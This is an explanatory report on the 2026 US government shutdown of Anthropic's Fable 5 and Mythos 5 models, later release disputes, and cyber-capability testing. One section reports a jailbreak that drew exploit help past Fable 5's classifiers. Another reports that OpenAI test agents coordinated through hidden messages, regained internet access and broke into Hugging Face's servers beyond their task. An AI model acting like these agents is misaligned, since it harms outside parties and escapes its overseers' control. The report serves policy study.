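# Repeated government decisions on releasing dual-use frontier AI models

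## The June 2026 shutdown and the decision it exemplifies

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that evening. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first explicit limit the US government had placed on releasing a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model among the most capable available at the time. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

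With such an order, the government decides whether a developer may offer a model, to whom, with which safeguards (measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help), and when the developer must withdraw a model already in use. American developers had mostly decided these matters themselves, sometimes after pre-release review, in which a government body tests a model before the public can use it. In June the Commerce Department decided them by letter, about a day after a warning reached the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, as S&P Global (2026) reported. An ad hoc shutdown is a withdrawal order issued without published criteria, an agreed standard of evidence or a set procedure.

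Three conditions make the decision hard, whoever takes it:

- **Capabilities and safeguards are difficult to measure.** The usual instrument is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards hold. A clean result shows only that the testers found no hole in the time they had.
- **Similar capabilities soon become available from other developers.** Some of those developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and which no one can recall. A regulator therefore has to estimate marginal risk: the harm expected if a model is available, minus the harm expected if it is not, given the other tools attackers have.
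- **The same skills serve defence and attack.** Finding flaws in software is the standard example of such a dual-use capability. A bank's engineers and a thief may put the same question to a model, and the right answer to both is the same piece of text.

### One model, released twice

The case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It restricted the model to members of Project Glasswing, a group that included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). The model could find previously unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic wanted software makers to patch their products before attackers had a comparable model. The programmer Simon Willison wrote the same day, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds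 necessary to me* (2026), that he thought the restriction was justified and expected others to reach the same level before long.

On 2 June, Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that it was adding about 150 organisations. This kind of arrangement, which gives different groups different capabilities or the same capabilities at different times, is called tiered access.

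On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a competitor, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic removed the cybersecurity blocks from Mythos 5. For both models, it began keeping all traffic for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse that no single request would reveal.

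A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A user can therefore get past them without obtaining anything dangerous, which leaves much room to dispute how serious any particular jailbreak is.

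Anthropic had some test results to support the launch. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a programme that rewards people for reporting weaknesses, and found no universal jailbreak. But the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, made progress towards one in a brief testing window. Anthropic disclosed this on launch day and said that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. The company had therefore told the public to expect some bypasses, but nobody had agreed what should happen when one was found.

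### From a warning to an order

Within two days, researchers testing Fable 5 for Amazon, which is among Anthropic's largest investors and also sells its models, found a way of prompting it that got past the safeguards. The model then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. This account comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after the dispute had ended.

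Accounts differ on how the finding reached the government. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else, and that White House officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering an administration request for feedback. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

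The accounts of Friday 12 June also differ. An official told Axios that the administration had talked with Anthropic for hours early that day and had failed to persuade it to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no details. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was an is-informed letter, which the department uses to tell one company that a named export now needs a licence. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

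Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend and that the talks had reached an impasse by the following Tuesday. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) lists the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the national cyber director, the White House science office and the National Security Agency (NSA) among the participants in the talks.

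The Commerce Department restored access in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The approved list included more than 100 US companies and agencies. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was then still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for the remaining Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad.

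Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier worked against the reported technique over 99% of the time, but acknowledged that it would also interrupt harmless coding work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for the government's own tests.

### Why an order about foreign nationals removed the models for everyone

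The order covered all foreign nationals, wherever they were, so in principle US citizens could have kept using both models. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export", so a French engineer in San Francisco counted the same as a customer in Paris. Anthropic already blocked access from certain countries, but it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

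The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), notes that the licence requirement extended to foreign nationals employed by Anthropic. This posed a further difficulty because, as Council on Foreign Relations president Michael Froman points out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, some of these employees had created the models and still maintained them.

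The partial restoration of 26 June avoided both problems. Lutnick named organisations and exempted their foreign employees along with Anthropic's, so nobody had to sort individuals by nationality.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government intended a total withdrawal, and that officials used export controls because they knew Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off. On this reading, the order restricted access by nationality only because the available law did. This is an inference about motive, but a fairly strong one. Cai and Haslett's government sources say that senior officials spent the 24 hours before the order urging Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, which would have taken it from Americans as well. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an official told Axios on the night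 of the order that the model had to stay "locked down".

### The rival accounts of the cause

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council and formerly the White House's lead on AI, made the administration's fullest case in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak of the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and, by Sacks's account, Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks also rejected the idea that such a bypass could be minor, since in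 his view it let people operate a cyberweapon. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem.

Anthropic disputed almost all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the letter contained no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor, publicly known vulnerabilities that other available models could also find. It argued that if such a finding justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, no developer could launch anything. Anthropic did not deny that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it objected that this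 block followed no statutory process and rested on no technical showing.

The two accounts of Anthropic's alleged refusal are closer than they sound. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic at first maintained that the issue was not real and needed no action, while a source close to the company said it had never refused to resolve the issue. On the day, Anthropic's people did tell officials that the jailbreak was simple and revealed no flaw in the safety systems. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market. It is therefore fairly safe to say that Anthropic declined to withdraw the model when officials first asked. It is harder to establish whether the company also declined to repair it. The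 dispute ended with a newly trained classifier, which Anthropic announced eighteen days after the order. Anthropic could hardly have produced the classifier within a 90-minute deadline, though it might have offered to start.

An outside expert sided with Anthropic on the severity of the finding. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day, and the model had done what its makers built it to do. Her view deserves weight, though Anthropic had chosen her and given her the report. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they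 were extraordinarily strong. That judgement is striking because the same department had issued the order, but it reached the public through Anthropic.

Other explanations involve events before the jailbreak. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes a person familiar with the matter who said that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on The Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic later informed officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean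 carrier*. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it to China, and a source close to Anthropic said that the company had cut off the access promptly when the government asked.

The Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. The White House told Axios that it first threatened Anthropic with such controls a couple of weeks before the order, over the foreign company's access. If so, the Amazon report may have been the occasion for a step that part of the government already wanted. The scope of the order fits this reading. Vetted partners also lost Mythos 5, which never had Fable 5's cybersecurity blocks. A worry about who those partners were would explain that, while a hole in Fable 5's safeguards does not. However, an Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House never raised Chinese access in the conversations about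 the jailbreak and the controls.

Many observers instead linked the order to the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had wanted a contract allowing it to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that no US business had received before and that Anthropic is challenging in court. Sacks wrote that anyone tying the June order to that dispute was wrong, and a White House official called the two unrelated. The case for a connection is circumstantial, and it is weakened by the fact that the administration had since resumed working with Anthropic, even approving the 111 organisations, and lifted the order within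 three weeks. Still, Transformer has a point that the history made it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a disliked company. Published criteria would have made it easier to tell which it was.

Officials also gave a reason that had little to do with Anthropic's conduct. On the night of the order, one of them told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that only a patch was needed, because a better classifier on Fable 5 would not improve a federal agency's defences. Another official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first, and that other companies' models did not yet reach that level.

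### What remains unknown

The order did not explain the government's reasons. Lutnick's letter cited the laws he was relying on but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reports from the text Bloomberg obtained. Most accounts of motive that appeared in June come from anonymous officials, people close to the companies, or Sacks, who wrote as an adviser about conversations he had held.

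It is also unclear whether the government had cleared Fable 5 for launch, and even Anthropic's side has given two accounts. One source close to the company said that it had notified the government several times and that the government did not object. In the later Axios report, Anthropic says that it received explicit approval. Failing to object is not the same as approving, particularly under the executive order of 2 June, which made pre-release review voluntary.

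The suspicion about China is the least documented part of the account. Albergotti could not establish which organisation had accessed Mythos, how it gained access, or how the White House found out. No one has explained how officials determined that Mythos crossed a threshold that rival models did not, or what that threshold was.

Froman doubts that the public will ever learn which grievance was decisive, and thinks the answer matters less than the lack of any federal law that would have required an answer. The terms of the settlement are also only partly public. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

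## Why governments will face this decision again

The June 2026 settlement covered two models from one company. It did not establish what officials would do about the next model with similar capabilities, or about a new weakness in an older model's safeguards. Both situations are likely to come up because ordinary AI development keeps producing them.

### How new cases arise

A model can develop dangerous skills that its developer did not train it for. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model became good at hacking because Anthropic trained it to write code, reason and work on its own. A model that understands a large program well enough to repair it can also break it. Every leading developer is trying to improve the same general skills, so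 any of them may discover after training that its model has abilities nobody planned.

Models' cyber abilities can improve quickly. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, whereas Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. The testers had told it to attack and given it network access, so the result shows that it could carry out such attacks, not that it would do so unprompted. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) explain that the model's skill at combining separate flaws into complete attacks was one of the main reasons for restricting it.

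Approving one model does little to settle whether to approve the next. The policy analyst Dean Ball (2026) pointed out in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that the government had asked Anthropic not to offer Mythos Preview more widely but had not objected when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone, although the two models performed similarly in some respects. Officials evidently thought Mythos was more dangerous. Ball expected OpenAI and other US developers to match Mythos soon, and each time one does, officials will have to make the comparison again.

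A restriction also leads to further decisions. Officials who hold a model back must decide who may use it in the meantime and what would have to change before everyone else can have it. According to Ball, the White House had already refused to let Anthropic give Mythos Preview to a somewhat larger group of infrastructure companies. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British government testers until US systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

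Officials can face this decision again even for a model they have already accepted. Fable 5 had not changed when the June order arrived, but researchers had found a new way to prompt it. In *AI #173*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz described the technique as little more than asking Fable 5 to fix the security flaws in a piece of code, which let a reader work out the flaws from the fixes. He argued that Anthropic could not stop this without removing the model's ability to write secure code. He was partly wrong, since the new classifier blocks the reported technique nearly every time, but the model still has the underlying skill and another prompt could draw it out. If a government treats every serious jailbreak as grounds for withdrawal, it will keep having to reconsider models that are already in use.

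Finally, hacking is only the first field to cause a crisis of this kind. Ball expects the range of risks that need testing to grow enormously, and each field needs its own experts, tests and thresholds. Officials may first hear about a new field through a rumour. In late November 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported talk among industry insiders that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Anthropic did not confirm this, and some experts thought the claims were overblown or mistaken. But if such a claim were true, a government would want to know before the model went on sale.

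New cases may also come faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

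### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that developers release 30 frontier models a year, and that each release has a 5% chance of causing a dispute with the government. These numbers are assumptions that show how the arithmetic works, not estimates. If the releases are independent of one another, the chance that a given release passes quietly is 0.95, and the chance that all 30 do is 0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.21. The chance of at least one dispute in the year is therefore

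1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79, or about 79%.

The average would be 1.5 disputes a year. Changing the assumptions changes the result considerably:

| Releases a year | Chance of a dispute per release | Chance of at least one dispute in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 26% |
| 30 | 5% | 79% |
| 30 | 10% | 96% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 60 | 5% | 95% |

With 30 releases a year, a dispute in any given year is more likely than not if each release has more than about a 2.3% chance of causing one. At 1% per release, most years would pass without a dispute, but the chance of at least one over five years is about 78%.

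The weakest assumption is that disputes are independent, because they probably cluster. Before the government had fully lifted its order against Anthropic, it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Suppose instead that half of all years are tense, with a 10% chance of a dispute per release, and the other half are calm, with no chance of one. The average chance per release is still 5%, but the chance of at least one dispute in a given year falls to 48%. In a tense year, officials would face three disputes on average.

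The calculation also leaves out disputes over models already on the market. If each of the 30 models has a further 2% chance of becoming a case again after launch, for example because of a jailbreak, the chance of at least one dispute rises from 79% to 88%.

### Biology, open-weight models and computing power

Three weeks after the government lifted the June order, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argued in *The Next Mythos Moments* that later cases would be harder. Both are fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Phillips-Robins advised the previous Commerce Secretary. They considered Mythos easy to deal with in some ways, because Project Glasswing gave software makers a head start on patching and they might have needed only a few weeks. They name three areas where a few weeks would not be enough.

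Biology is one area where governments will face this decision again. Training models to be software engineers made them good at hacking, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect that training them for biological research, a top goal of the leading laboratories, will similarly help criminals and hostile states design chemical and biological weapons. Software can be patched, but protecting a population from these weapons requires vaccines, protective equipment and resilient infrastructure, which take a long time to prepare. A government that starts only when a dangerous model appears would have to hold the model back for much longer or release it before the defences are ready.

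When officials review a model that stays on its developer's servers, they can take its safeguards into account. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so officials have to judge it as though it had none. The standard for approval may then be so high that few capable models could meet it. Officials also can't reverse a mistaken release once people have downloaded the model.

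Leicht and Phillips-Robins' last case is a shortage of computing power. Exporting chips is a different decision from releasing a model, but the supply of computing power affects both. Officials reportedly gave limited computing power as one reason for delaying the wider rollout of Mythos. If the US armed forces come to depend on AI while chips are scarce, the government may regret having sold chips abroad that it can't get back. Leicht and Phillips-Robins acknowledge that critics say there are enough chips for now and that electricity is the real bottleneck.

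The first outcome they fear is overreaction. An administration with no prepared tests or standards can do little except ban a model, and if civilian agencies lack the expertise, the decision will tend to pass to the military and intelligence services, which prefer secrecy and central control. They think officials could easily extend a ban like the one in June to open-weight models developed in the US, or even to those running on US servers. The second is that officials recognise the danger only after the weights are public or the chips are overseas, when they can do nothing but accept the consequences.

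An improvised process could also discourage developers from sharing information. If officials act on whatever happens to reach them, a developer that finds dangerous biological capabilities in its own model has a reason to keep quiet. So far, though, companies have continued to disclose at least some problems.

They recommend preparing before the next case. They want CAISI to expand and to develop tests for open-weight models on the assumption that the safeguards will fail. (CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).) For biology, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new pathogens and stockpiling equipment. They also want more data centres in the US and allied countries, and firmer limits on chip exports elsewhere.

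The open-weight case had already begun. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and the administration reportedly revived a proposal to ban Chinese models, citing cybersecurity. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, noted that such a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce once people could download the weights. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary republished by ChinaTechNews, added that a US ban would leave the models available to everyone else in the world, including attackers.

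Neither feared outcome has fully occurred. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over allegations that they copied American models. Zhou instead describes a combination of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. But in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report on Chinese AI models that American businesses already used these models widely and that much of this use was hard to track. This leaves the government with almost no options, at least for the models already in circulation.

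Computing power has proved easier to control than the weights. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that the Commerce Department introduced a rule in November tightening Chinese developers' access to advanced computing. The restrictions cover some computing resources outside China and could delay the next model from the Chinese developer Z.AI from November into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (2026). Such a delay gives officials time to prepare for the next open-weight release but has no effect on weights already released. None of these disputes concerned biology, so that part of the forecast remains untested.

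### The break-in at Hugging Face

A case that fits none of the three categories was under way before Leicht and Phillips-Robins published. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran them in isolated virtual computers but let them install software through an internal service called Artifactory. In May, during training, agents had begun leaving each other messages in Artifactory and found they could reach the internet through it. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after an outage, but the staff leading the work did not understand what the agents had been doing. By 8 July, the agents had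 restored the message board and the internet connection.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Stuck agents looked for solutions elsewhere. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. Over the next two days, agents used these credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take over parts of the platform. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Most of the agents already had the hidden answer but wrongly believed that the grader required more, so the attack did not improve their scores. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

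Outside researchers checked part of this account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days that two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. Redwood Research notes that almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, and that the agreed scope excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's existing models, accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

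An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the rest of the break-in. A government that examined models only before launch would have had no reason to look at it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins had warned in passing that some of the most serious risks might come from the use of models inside the companies, and the break-in supports that warning. It also complicates the case for pre-release review, because the agents escaped during the kind of test that such review depends on. To find out what the models could do, OpenAI had run them with weaker safeguards than its products have. It later found that adding the standard ChatGPT setup could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

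OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to have comparable capabilities soon. Axios reported that OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, Astra, so a failure inside the laboratory did affect a release, though the developer made the decision. Axios also reported that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI found that the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own finding, made in hindsight, but it suggests that fairly ordinary precautions could prevent a repetition.

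### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei described several delays at Anthropic, which some headlines treated as one. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), it wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows human intentions and values. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the postponement.

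Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" more capable models require. The six-week delay applies to the training of the next model, while Amodei tied the release pause to the quality of the classifiers. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

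The question from June had come up again at Anthropic, and this time the company answered it without an order. If developers regularly did this, governments would have fewer disputes to settle. But Anthropic chose the standard and judged its own classifiers against it, and the pause does not bind competitors. Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he asks for legislation on the pace of development. He called six weeks a substantial delay because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind; ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher that day.

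Delaying a release also only postpones the decision. When the next model is ready, somebody will again have to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, and that model will probably be more capable.

### The case that the alarm was false

James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), thinks the June order addressed an exaggerated danger. Much commercial software has always contained flaws that attackers can exploit, he argues, and people have used automated tools to find them for years. Mythos is the latest of these tools, and it is faster. At least four other countries have hacking capabilities close to those of the US, and China says it has two or three programmes that find vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos. On this view, withholding the model denied adversaries very little and made foreign customers see American suppliers as unreliable. Lewis would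 rather require companies to use AI to make their software safer.

He also objects to the standard of evidence. He writes that governments control missiles and chemical weapons because they have seen what these weapons do, while the threat from AI remains hypothetical. If intelligence agencies had proof, he argues, the government should have published some of it.

Lewis is right about the missing evidence, but the claim that Mythos added little is harder to defend. The UK AI Security Institute found it a step up from earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compares results from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and calls Mythos a major advance in developing exploits, the part of an attack that turns a known flaw into a working intrusion. No criminal directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but they did enter a real company's production systems. This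 makes the danger less hypothetical, though it does not show that the June order was a sensible response.

Lewis expects the disputes to continue because he thinks public fear of AI drives them, and he predicts "more false alarms in the future". Leicht and Phillips-Robins also expect governments to face this decision again, but they disagree with Lewis about how often the danger will be real. A standard of evidence would be useful in either case, because officials need one both to dismiss false alarms and to act on real ones.

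A more hopeful argument is that each crisis fades as defenders adapt. Mythos finds flaws that were already there, as Ball points out, and software companies have strong reasons to fix them. Once they do, the next model of the same strength has fewer flaws to find. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to respond to the break-in, according to ChinaTechNews. Ball concludes that capabilities like Mythos's could eventually improve security, provided that many defenders, large and small, can use them.

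In the earlier illustration, adaptation lowers the chance of a dispute over each release. If that chance started at 5% and halved each year, the chance of at least one dispute would fall from 79% in the first year to 53% in the second and 31% in the third. The argument works best for software that somebody maintains and updates. It is weaker where a stronger model finds flaws that its predecessors missed, and weaker still for biology, where defences take years to build. New kinds of danger would also raise the chance again.

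Lewis's position would gain support if models as capable as Mythos became widely available and successful attacks did not increase. If the argument from adaptation is right, each new model will find fewer serious flaws in software that earlier models have already examined, and each release will cause fewer disputes. Leicht and Phillips-Robins would have the better case if investigators traced serious damage to a released model, or if a developer found that a model had dangerous biological skills without having been trained for them.

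A year with few serious attacks would be difficult to interpret, because the reason might be that developers and governments had restricted the most capable models. Open-weight models offer a better test, because developers lose control of them on publication, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If an open-weight model with the abilities of Mythos circulated for a year without a rise in serious attacks, the restrictions could hardly be the reason.

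## Measuring what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold

A government deciding on a model's release needs to measure what the model could help someone do without safeguards (its capability) and how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards (their strength). The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how developers in this industry association connect the two by setting a capability threshold, testing whether a model has reached it, and adding safeguards if the model could enable serious harm without them.

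CAISI measures capabilities and safeguards separately. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff ran capability tests on versions of the leading US models with classifiers and other system-level safeguards switched off, then ran safeguard tests on the versions that the public uses. The models kept their trained-in refusals in both sets of tests, so the capability scores may still be a little low.

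The June dispute involved both the model's capabilities and its safeguards. Sacks claimed that a hole in Fable 5's safeguards gave users the cyber capabilities of Mythos. To check that claim, a tester has to find out what users could do by exploiting the hole and, separately, what the model can do without any safeguards.

### Task sets

Most cyber testing starts with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. UK AISI has 96 such tasks and uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts the 70 by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten, and 8 need more than ten. Until April 2025, no model could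 complete an expert task. Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

UK AISI also reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend too. These estimates are rough because the institute timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

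CAISI uses ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches on the way to running its own code on the target. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, Claude Opus 4.8 38% and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 21%.

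On CTF-Archive, CAISI's own collection of difficult capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview 66%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly three points, so the two models are too close to rank. In the spring, GPT-5.5 went on general sale while Mythos Preview was held back. The CTF-Archive results alone give no reason for that difference, but the ExploitBench results do. Anyone who publishes a capability threshold therefore has to name the test as well as the score.

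### Simulated networks

Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion may need dozens of steps across many machines. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about his work there, Ghanem (2025) also described the older tasks as unrealistic and poor at representing the monitoring that defenders use. The institute began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses to exploit.

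UK AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps to take over all of it, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI published the spring results below, and the July results come from its joint assessment with CAISI of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2026).

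| Model | Reported in 2026 | Full takeovers in 10 attempts | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 | not given |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 | not given |
| Most capable US models | July | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 | 17 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. The early version got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

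Ten attempts at "The Last Ones" alone are too few to be confident that the newer version was better. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate of about 26% to 88%. The average number of steps is a steadier measure because even failed attempts contribute to it.

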